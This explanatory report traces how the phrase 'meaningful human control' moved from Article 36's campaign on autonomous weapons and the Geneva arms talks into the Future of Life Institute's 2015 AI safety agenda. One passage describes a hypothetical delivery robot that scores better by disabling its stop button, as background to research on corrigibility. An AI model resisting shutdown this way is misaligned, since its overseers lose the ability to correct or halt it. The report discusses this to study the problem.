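# Meaningful human control: from the campaign against autonomous weapons to AI safety research

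## Autonomous weapons, human oversight and what makes a problem technical

Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough for their control to be more than nominal. The British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013 for international talks on autonomous weapons, and other writers have since extended it to the decisions of AI systems outside war. The phrase reached AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation founded the year before, funded two projects that used it, one on weapons policy and one on machine learning. The two fields need different things from the phrase, because diplomats need wording that many governments can accept and machine learning researchers need something they can test.

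### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most of the debate uses a definition from the United States. Under a directive that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, an autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision changed "human operator" to "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning seems to be the same. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the department 90 days to update the directive.

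The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what people in the arms talks call the critical functions: identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. Automating other functions doesn't make a weapon autonomous, so a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself doesn't qualify if a person chooses its targets. A gun fixed to a wall does qualify if it chooses its own. The weapon doesn't have to be sophisticated. Israel's Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy radar emitters as early as the 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026.

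Not everyone accepts the American wording. Britain's Ministry of Defence long reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, a standard the Harpy falls far short of. Heather Roff, who led the funded project on weapons, objected that nobody knows what "select" means or how it differs from "detect", as Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (2016). If a commander sends a drone to attack any radar in a given area, one could say that he selected the targets by type and place and the drone only found them, or that he selected nothing because he doesn't know which radars are there.

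A weapon may also be capable of more autonomy than its owners allow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. The same drone could therefore operate with or without human control depending on a setting or a standing order, and an outsider who inspected it could not tell which applied.

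### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by the operator's position relative to a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the three common terms to American categories. A weapon with a person *in* the loop engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. The US military calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and they include "fire and forget" missiles that nobody steers after launch. A weapon with a person *on* the loop selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A weapon with the person *out of* the loop also selects and engages targets by itself, but nobody needs to watch it.

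The match is imperfect, because the primer separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones, whereas the wording DefenseScoop quotes includes them as one kind of autonomous weapon. The lower boundary is also blurry. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets.

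The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much judgment is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the setting, and the US government has said the word is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service reads the standard as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. American policy therefore does not depend on a "human in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development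 and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from that review.

Roff thought that talk of humans "in the loop" did some damage. Kumar recounts how she used what the British defence ministry calls the empty hangar problem. Nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find it empty because the plane has gone to war on its own. People will always decide to use these weapons, so someone will always be in some loop, and identifying that person tells us little about the quality of the control.

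Human oversight is a broad term for any arrangement by which a person watches, approves, corrects or stops an AI system, whether or not the arrangement works. It covers both a soldier with an abort button and an editor who checks machine translations.

### The law of war and the "attack"

Why would anyone insist on a person in the first place? Part of the answer is ethical, but a good deal of it comes from the law of war, which places duties on people and none on machines. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, set out the duties that matter most here:

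- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precaution.** They must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be disproportionate.

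All three apply to an *attack*, which the law defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. It is fairly obvious when an attack with a rifle starts, but lawyers disagree about when one starts with a drone that circles for hours. On one view, it starts when the weapon detects or selects something. Boulanin and colleagues say it starts when the weapon is activated, because from then on anyone in the area who fits its target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors haven't found them yet.

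When legal duties apply depends on when an attack is taken to begin. If it begins at activation, a single attack may include several uses of force over several hours, and the commander's initial judgement has to remain valid for all of them. For example, a radar that stood on an empty hill at noon may be parked beside a clinic by four o'clock. If each detection instead began a new attack, the legal duties would apply at moments when no person was deciding anything.

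At a 2019 workshop held by Boulanin and colleagues, experts disagreed over whether technology could ever take over these judgements. Some saw only engineering limits, which better weapons might remove, while others held that the law requires a person to weigh values in context, however good the weapon becomes. Both camps agreed on the kinds of control that users should have in the meantime. Users can limit the weapon itself, such as its target types, area and running time. They can also control the surroundings, by using it only where there are no civilians, or supervise the weapon and step in. Only supervision needs somebody at a screen during the attack. A commander who sets a ten-minute limit over open sea has exercised real control even if they never touch the weapon again, which is one reason the number of people in the loop is a poor guide to how much control people have.

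### The Geneva talks

Governments have debated autonomous weapons mainly within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty, in force since 1983, restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members took up the subject in 2014 in informal meetings of experts, and from 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. At the review conference of November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The other states had to settle for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 member countries will continue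 talks until 2028.

In Geneva, a rule like this favors language that disagreeing governments can each read in their own way, because a precise threshold gives every government something to object to. So vagueness probably helped a phrase like "meaningful human control", at least at first, but the vagueness was also an obstacle for anyone who wanted to run an experiment on it.

### AI safety research and the line between accidents and misuse

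Between 2014 and 2016, AI safety was a small field of a few non-profit organisations and university groups and some researchers inside AI companies. They studied how to build systems that reliably do what their designers want, and many had in mind future systems far more capable than any that existed. One of their problems, later called scalable oversight, was how to supervise AI systems well when human attention is scarce or the work is too complex for a person to judge unaided.

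People in the field commonly separated accidents, in which a system causes harm its operator did not intend, from misuse, in which the operator intends or accepts the harm. A warehouse robot that breaks goods because its designers rewarded only speed has caused an accident, while using a language model to run a fraud is misuse. The distinction was useful because the remedies differ. Better objectives and testing can prevent accidents, but they do not stop an operator who wants the harm, and may even help that operator. The research agendas of those years dealt mostly with accidents.

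The distinction between accidents and misuse fits weapons badly. If an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians because its software mistook the bus for a missile launcher, that is an accident. If the commander wanted to hit the bus, it is misuse. It is also misuse if he released the weapon in a busy town knowing that buses would match its target profile, because he accepted the harm, but from the outside this would look just like the accident. A weapon also does harm when it works properly, so the definition of misuse, taken literally, would cover a lawful strike on enemy soldiers. This suggests that the definition was not written with armies in mind.

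Some of the American directive reads like accident prevention. Designers must make failures unlikely and limit their consequences, and a weapon that cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask for more input. But those who demand meaningful human control want accountability as well as accident prevention. They want a person who would catch the software's mistake about the bus, and also a person who would have to answer for the decision to release the weapon in a town.

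### A test for a technical problem

"Technical" can be a vague word of praise, but here it has a narrow meaning. The test for it was written for this report and doesn't come from any treaty, standard or research paper. A problem counts as technical if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Is there a specified system, a specified overseer and a specified task?
2. Is there a quantity to measure?
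3. Is there an experiment that could show failure?
4. Is there a way to compare one method with another?

In a hypothetical non-military example, a hospital uses a program that suggests doses of a blood thinner, and a clinician approves or changes each dose before a nurse gives it. The system is the program, the overseer is the clinician, and the task is to stop wrong doses.

How often the clinician approves the program's suggestions is a nearly useless measure of oversight. Suppose the program gets 20 doses wrong in every 1,000. A careful clinician rejects exactly those 20. A careless one barely reads the screen and rejects 20 at random, which on average catches fewer than one of the wrong doses. Both have approved 98% of the suggestions. A better measure is the share of wrong doses the clinician catches, together with the share of correct doses the clinician needlessly changes.

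Researchers can test whether a clinician's approval catches a program's dosing errors by planting 50 wrong doses among 1,000 simulated cases, which puts no patient at risk, and counting how many the clinician catches. If the clinician catches 10, the approval step is close to a formality, whatever the hospital's policy calls it. To compare methods, the researchers can run similar cases with a screen that also shows the patient's kidney function, or with a rule that the clinician writes down a dose before seeing the program's. If the clinician catches 35 of the 50 with one of these methods and makes no more needless changes, that method is better.

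By contrast, a line in the hospital's rulebook saying that clinicians shall keep meaningful control over dosing gets no further than the first question. It may still be a good rule, and may be just what a court needs after something goes wrong. But a researcher couldn't make progress on it until somebody specified the measure and the experiment.

For weapons, it looks feasible to turn parts of meaningful human control into technical problems. Researchers can test distinction because they know which vehicles on a test range are launchers and which are buses, and they can count how many errors an operator stops. They can also test one part of precaution by measuring whether an operator aborts in time when civilians walk into view. Proportionality is much harder to test. Boulanin and colleagues stress that civilian harm and military advantage are dissimilar values whose relation nobody can fix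 in numbers, so researchers have no correct answer to compare with the operator's. Any technical problem called meaningful human control would probably have covered only part of what the campaigners and lawyers meant by it.

Part of the problem might have been enough to start a line of research. Could "meaningful human control" have named a technical problem in this sense if someone had specified the weapon, the operator and what to measure? It mostly did not, so how did the people who adopted the phrase use it instead?

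## How Article 36 brought the phrase into the arms talks, 2013–2016

The phrase began as a complaint about British policy. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In its April paper *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 welcomed the promise but doubted that it ruled out much. The Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war.

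The minister and the ministry did not strictly contradict each other. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even if the weapon is fully autonomous, so a government could let the aircraft choose its own targets and still claim that a human controlled it. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to close that gap. It named three requirements and allowed that there might be more:

- **Information.** The operator and the others who plan an attack need to know about the target area, the reason for treating a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
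- **Action.** A person must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 also disliked the ministry's description of distinction and proportionality as problems that are hard "for a machine to solve". In its view, nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage, because the law requires a person to make a moral choice there. It thought handing that choice to software would change the law, however well the software performed. Article 36, which coined the phrase, was therefore already wary of treating at least part of meaningful human control as an engineering problem.

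### The person at the fire button

In November 2013 Article 36 took the phrase to Geneva in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for CCW delegates. Its central example is a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about what is happening.

This person is in the loop in the strictest sense, since the weapon never fires without a human act. But an engineer could wire the light straight to the weapon and it would hit exactly the same targets. If the light comes on forty times, and three of those times the sensors have found a school bus, all three buses would still be hit without the person. The example therefore shows that pressing a button is not enough for control, and that a human authorising every shot is no defence. Accountability would also mean little, because a court could punish the person for hitting buses they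 had no way of knowing about.

The example sets only a low minimum. It does not establish how much more than a light the person would need, or whether a blurred image shown for two seconds before each press would be enough.

In the memorandum, Article 36 asked governments "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" It wanted them to start with weapons they already owned, such as sensor-fused munitions like the German SMArt 155. A commander fires the munition into a chosen area, where its sensors search for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The munition strikes the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could have a similar heat signature. Article 36 asked which civilian objects fit the profiles of existing weapons and what research governments had done to find out. In its update the following May, Article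 36 (2014) noted that neither the manufacturers nor the governments had published an answer.

Both versions count limits on area and time as control, because a commander should know what else is in a small, fixed area during a short search. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile finds targets by comparing radar returns with a stored signature, and operators can confine it to a designated area. This limit did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, which required a person to watch the attack until impact.

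### Why "individual attacks"

In its early papers, Article 36 tied control to individual attacks because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to attacks. The group accepted that one attack may include several targets but objected to a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without anyone making a new judgement.

In a background paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, Article 36 warned that governments might stretch the word "attack" to cover a whole operation. A commander could then approve the operation because its expected results look acceptable overall, even though some of its strikes would be unlawful if judged individually. Its example was a weapon that strikes the vehicles of an armoured group one by one. A single legal judgement might reasonably cover all the strikes if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles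 spread out, the commander understands less about their surroundings, and at some point a single judgement can't cover them all. Article 36 conceded that existing law does not fix that point.

Later legal writing supports the demand for judgement about particular targets. The Red Cross committee holds that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement in context (ICRC, 2026). Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object that the weapon will hit, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon.

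Some lawyers argue that the demand adds nothing to existing law. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, attackers must already gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, so the information requirement only repeats the law. Article 36 agreed that the law implied human control over attacks but wanted a treaty to state it. The British doctrine note gave the group some reason to want this, since the ministry had found nothing in the same law to stop an aircraft from firing by itself.

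### An adjective left open

By 2016 Article 36 based the phrase on two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and that a person pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not count as control. "Meaningful" marked a threshold somewhere above that, which governments were to define. Other adjectives, such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", would have done nearly as well, but Article 36 preferred "meaningful" because it was general and suggested human meaning rather than an administrative procedure. It argued that critics who called the word vague had missed the point, since any substitute would be just as vague until governments defined it. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a paper from the funded project on weapons, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that the particulars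 had stayed open "so as to foster conversation and agreement".

Article 36 had sounded less open in 2013. Its first paper called for a "robust definition", and its director, Thomas Nash, demanded a "watertight policy" from the British government, as IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported. These demands are compatible with the group's later openness if governments were always supposed to write the definition, but that openness looks more deliberate in hindsight than it did at the start.

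The phrase worked well in diplomacy. Delegations from 87 countries came to the CCW's first expert meeting in May 2014. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland among those that spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks. The chair's draft report recorded that many speakers found the notion potentially useful and others wanted further study. A US official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading".

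*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, has the best figures. At least nine states referred to human control at the 2014 meeting, and at least 27 did so in 2015. Only nine had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by November 2015. States evidently found it much easier to endorse human control, or at least to say it was worth discussing, than to call for a ban. The counts overstate agreement on the phrase itself, though, because they include states that spoke of "appropriate" or "effective" control. At least 18 states wanted more discussion of the idea, and the Czech Republic, which supported it, said the challenging part was establishing what it would entail.

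### The American alternative

The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is older than Article 36's. It appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch, in *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), described the directive as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

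The American formula differs from Article 36's mainly in using "judgment" instead of "control", since "appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful". Human Rights Watch thought the two formulas seemed to have the same aim, but that "control" was more likely to give people the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. Israel, which also preferred "judgment", argued that people already exercise it when they design, test and deploy a weapon, so no new requirement was needed. If that is right, a weapon could satisfy the American formula through decisions made years before it fires, whereas Article 36 wanted somebody to judge the attack itself.

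The directive attached practical requirements to its formula. Testers had to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. After any later change to the software, they had to check that the critical safety features still worked. The interface had to be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also barred supervised defensive systems from selecting people as targets under the ordinary approval route. Engineers could work directly from most of these requirements, but hardly from Article 36's three. Before a weapon was fielded, senior officials also had to confirm that it had "demonstrated the capability" to allow appropriate judgement, but the directive set no measurable standard for deciding whether it had.

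### Filling in the phrase

As the phrase spread, speakers often left out what humans were supposed to control. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, put a blank after "meaningful human control over" and noted that people were filling it with weapon systems, critical functions or individual attacks. These are different demands. For example, a navy might have control over a missile defence system because it can switch the system off at any time, even though nobody aboard the ship judges individual interceptions.

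UNIDIR discussed eight parameters that bear on control, including knowledge of the weapon, limits on area and time, predictability, and whether the weapon moves or stays in place. It acknowledged that some of these could easily fail. For example, a time limit achieves little if the weapon reactivates itself whenever the time runs out. UNIDIR also did not think the phrase necessarily needed a precise definition, since the law of war already bans "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

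UNIDIR also considered a rival, more technical approach. Before a weapon was deployed, testers could measure how predictably it complied with the law of war and compare the result with the record of human soldiers. UNIDIR saw the appeal but doubted that test conditions would match the battlefield. It also worried about the data that would be used in place of legal judgement, and questioned whether anyone would accept an algorithm that classed all males aged 15 to 45 as combatants. It concluded that setting rules for these weapons would be "primarily a social and political process".

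Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They gave the most practical answer of the period to the question of how much information a person needs. They warned that without a definition the phrase risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control.

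Horowitz and Scharre tested definitions against weapons that armies already use without controversy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group, had asked for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, without an operator pressing a button for each target. A definition that outlawed all of these weapons would not identify whatever was new about autonomy.

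Horowitz and Scharre also used the fire-button example, which they traced to a 2012 article by Peter Asaro. They compared the person pressing the button with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, much as the person in the example relies on the light. But the pilot also uses knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the general situation to decide whether to fire. This explains the difference well, but a definition fitted to present weapons makes it hard to show that any of them lacks meaningful control. Article 36, by contrast, had raised sensor-fused munitions partly because it doubted that governments had them under control.

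Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic used the phrase differently, to argue for a ban. They took it to mean control over selecting and engaging targets in each attack, and argued that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. Part of their case was that a commander who could not have prevented a robot's unlawful act would probably escape liability for it, and that punishing the robot would be pointless.

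They found precedents in older treaties. A 1907 convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The treaty shows that governments can write human control into law, but its distinction is easier to apply than one based on whether the control is meaningful. An inspector can check a mine for a tripwire but can't tell from a remote control whether the soldier holding it understands what is in front of the mine or presses the button whenever a light comes on.

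### The pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, objected to the phrase in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Ekelhof wrote that it had won wide support but that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice", and that the debate ignored how armed forces operate.

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ekelhof had described an F-16 pilot who is to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot studies a briefing package, loads the coordinates and flies to where the bomb can reach the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and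 the pilot presses the switch. The pilot probably never sees the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis.

This is an ordinary mission with a crewed aircraft and no autonomous weapon, but the pilot's last act looks uncomfortably like pressing "fire" when a light comes on. One can answer that the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do. Ekelhof thought that asking about the pilot's control was probably the wrong question. Many people share control by setting objectives, choosing targets, estimating harm and selecting weapons, so Ekelhof asked instead whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, estimated that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Software that helps them choose targets might therefore weaken human control even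 if a person releases every bomb.

Other work supports this view. Roorda (2015) had already argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* that forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if people kept making the critical decisions about when and how to use them. The American research organisation CNA (2018) studied recent battlefield experience and concluded that focusing narrowly on the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately.

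In 2016, before Ekelhof called the phrase vague, Article 36 had explained that it was left open so that governments would have something to negotiate. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the phrase lacks a definition, but it does less to answer Ekelhof's other complaint, that people were looking for control in the wrong place. The early papers are better on that point than the debate that followed. The 2013 information requirement covered "others responsible for attack planning" as well as the operator, and Roff, writing later for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, noted that the earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon. The 2016 paper accepted that information may come from a wider system of people and machines, provided that it is brought together somewhere in an informed judgement. In the F-16 case, that presumably happened at the headquarters where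 the commander approved the target. The early papers could accommodate this case, but they gave no method for finding the right person in a less clear one.

### The phrase under the four-part test

Article 36 used the phrase without clearly specifying the system, the overseer or the task. The system can be any weapon, the overseer can be an operator or a whole planning staff, and the task is to judge an "attack" whose boundaries the group itself called uncertain. All three are much more clearly specified for the sensor-fused munition, where the system is a particular shell, the overseer is the commander who picks the search area, and the task is to avoid hitting anything but military vehicles.

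Article 36 also offered a partial way to compare levels of control. It argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation always means less control. By this rule, a weapon operating for ten minutes over one square kilometre is under more control than one operating for two hours over the same area. But the rule can't rank ten minutes over a large area against two hours over a small one, and the paper's "tests of 'sufficiency'" include no numbers for how much control is enough.

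Researchers could have tested officers' control over the munition by showing them the information available before a strike, asking them to predict which vehicles in the search area would match its heat profile, and checking the predictions against what the sensors found on a test range. If officers repeatedly failed to predict that tractors and buses would match, researchers could have counted those errors as failures of control. They could then have compared the effects of a smaller search area, a shorter search and a better briefing. None of the papers from 2013 to 2016 included such a trial, and Article 36 had little reason to run one because it wanted governments to negotiate a legal requirement. As Article 36 used it, the phrase therefore fails the test, although the group's best example contained most of what a technical problem would have needed.

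## The phrase in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research agenda and open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), a longer document published with the letter, gave examples of such research. It listed meaningful human control, which Article 36 had wanted governments to define, as a topic for scientists to study. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and the institute's president. Heather Roff was one of many people who gave them feedback.

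### Five uses in the January document

The phrase occurs five times in the document, and not always with the same meaning. One use is in a list of legal and ethical questions, where Russell and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them, and whether governments could enforce such a ban. They also asked how "meaningful human control" over weapons should be defined if the weapons turned out to be permissible, and cited three works, two of them by Roff. The phrase is in quotation marks there, like a term borrowed from another field. The other four uses have no quotation marks and read like ordinary English.

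The computer science part of the document divides research on reliable AI into four areas. Verification means proving that a system satisfies its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that satisfies its specification doesn't still do something unwanted. Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control means giving people "meaningful human control over an AI system" once it is running, which Russell and colleagues explained with an engineer's question, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

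The research agenda's example of a validity failure, a robot vacuum cleaner, also helps explain control. The designers tell the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. Verification wouldn't catch this, because the robot meets its specification. With control, somebody could still stop the robot and give it a better goal, such as a clean floor.

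The phrase appears twice more in the short section on control. For some safety-critical systems, "especially vehicles and weapons platforms", the document suggests keeping "some form of meaningful human control", with a person in the loop, on the loop or in some other arrangement. Any of these would need technical work. This is the closest the document comes to connecting the arms debate with computer science. It cites UNIDIR's 2014 report, an odd choice because UNIDIR had concluded that setting rules for these weapons would be mainly a social and political process. The document's examples of technical work aren't about weapons. They begin with how to transfer control between a car's automated navigation and its driver, and go on to how teams of people and computers should divide their tasks so that human judgement goes to the decisions where it is most valuable.

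Handing control of a car back to its driver could pass the four-part test fairly easily. The system is the car, the overseer is the driver, and the task is to take over before a hazard. Researchers could count how many drivers in a simulator take over in time with ten seconds' warning and how many with five. Russell and colleagues suggested no such measure, which is reasonable in a list of priorities, but they also offered no equivalent problem for weapons.

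In the remaining use, Russell and colleagues reported an argument that "maintaining meaningful human control" over future systems with very general abilities will often be harder. The main reason is that a system can often do better at its task if people can't stop it. Suppose a delivery robot chooses whatever plan delivers the most parcels. It delivers 100 a day, but on one day in ten its operators stop it halfway, so it averages 95. If it disabled the stop button it would average 100, so a plan that includes disabling the button scores better, even if nobody programmed the robot to resist. Researchers call a system without this tendency *corrigible*, and Russell and colleagues thought work on corrigible systems looked tractable. Article 36's early papers don't discuss this problem. A sensor-fused munition may be impossible to call back after firing, but it doesn't act to prevent a recall.

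### Who controls what, and when

The document therefore uses the phrase for both a weapons policy question and an area of engineering. It does not define the phrase for weapons, so the middle column of this table takes that meaning from Article 36's papers.

| | Weapons policy | Control as a research area |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | Commanders and operators | The system's builders, or others entitled to correct it |
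| What do they control? | The use of force in an attack | The system's behaviour, its goals and whether it keeps running |
| When? | Before and during each attack | At any time after the system starts to operate |
| Against which failure? | An attack that nobody has judged or will answer for, even if the weapon works properly | A design mistake discovered late, or a system that resists correction |

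A weapon can be under one kind of control without the other. Suppose engineers can halt and reprogram a drone by radio at any moment, while its operator presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. The engineers can correct the drone, but nobody is judging its attacks. Now suppose a commander fires a sensor-fused munition into a small field that scouts have just checked and found to contain only enemy tanks. The commander has judged the attack and will answer for it, but nobody can correct the munition once it is in the air.

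The engineer's question also suits accidents much better than misuse. If a commander releases a weapon in a busy town and accepts that it will hit buses, the system has no engineering fault to fix. Security, as the document defines it, doesn't cover this case either, because the commander is an authorised user.

Article 36 noticed both meanings. In a post written before the CCW's April 2015 meeting, it drew attention to the need to define meaningful human control over weapons and to find technical ways of maintaining it as systems develop. It seems to have regarded these as two parts of the same job. But the group also repeated its demand that people make legal decisions and reason morally in each individual attack, which being able to repair a system afterwards wouldn't satisfy.

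### How the wording changed by 2017

The institute also wrote a longer guide for potential grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It repeats all five uses and adds pages of specific questions on other subjects, such as which software bugs are most hazardous and how to confine a powerful system to one computer. The short-term section on control, which mentions vehicles and weapons, adds no new questions. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the short-term section on security adds none either. Still, an applicant looking for a concrete technical question about meaningful human control would have found little there.

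Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) kept all five uses when they published the agenda under the same title in the winter issue of *AI Magazine*. They slightly changed the January question about weapons, from how to distribute responsibility and liability within the chain of command to how responsibility could "remain associated with specific human actors", which is closer to Article 36's demand for accountability. They also added a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour such weapons. They did not change the definition of control as a research area.

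By January 2017 the wording had moved away from weapons. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (Mallah, 2017) mapped the field in preparation for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. The introduction to its chapter on control uses the phrase three times, partly in sentences reused from the earlier text. But the sentence that had named vehicles and weapons platforms now says only that keeping such control is "often desirable". Mallah added a useful condition, that the system should have a clear expectation of whether the person is skilled and ready enough for what it will require of them.

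The 2017 chapter lists methods under headings that include corrigibility, control transfer, scalable oversight and monitoring, but none of its headings contains the phrase. For example, one method under scalable oversight trains a system when people can score only a few of its attempts. The system learns to predict the scores and uses its predictions for the rest. The method has a clear overseer and a quantity to measure, and researchers can compare it with other methods without calling the result meaningful human control. The landscape document has no heading for weapons. Mallah gave misuse by a system's own operators one short paragraph, in the chapter on security, and called technical work on it "very underexplored".

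### The July letter and the call for a ban

At the end of July 2015 the institute helped organise another open letter, this time only about autonomous weapons. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced it at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires.

The letter defined autonomous weapons much as the American directive does. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the signatories believed such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and warned of a "virtually inevitable" arms race. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and to the physicists who had supported treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. The letter on the Future of Life Institute's website ends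 by calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the early signatories. A later count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) found 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981, or about 15%, were AI and robotics researchers. Article 36's *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned* named the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories. These famous names probably got the letter into the news. The researchers' signatures are better evidence of opinion in the field, and they included those of 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. But we can't tell from a list of signatures what share of all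 AI researchers agreed.

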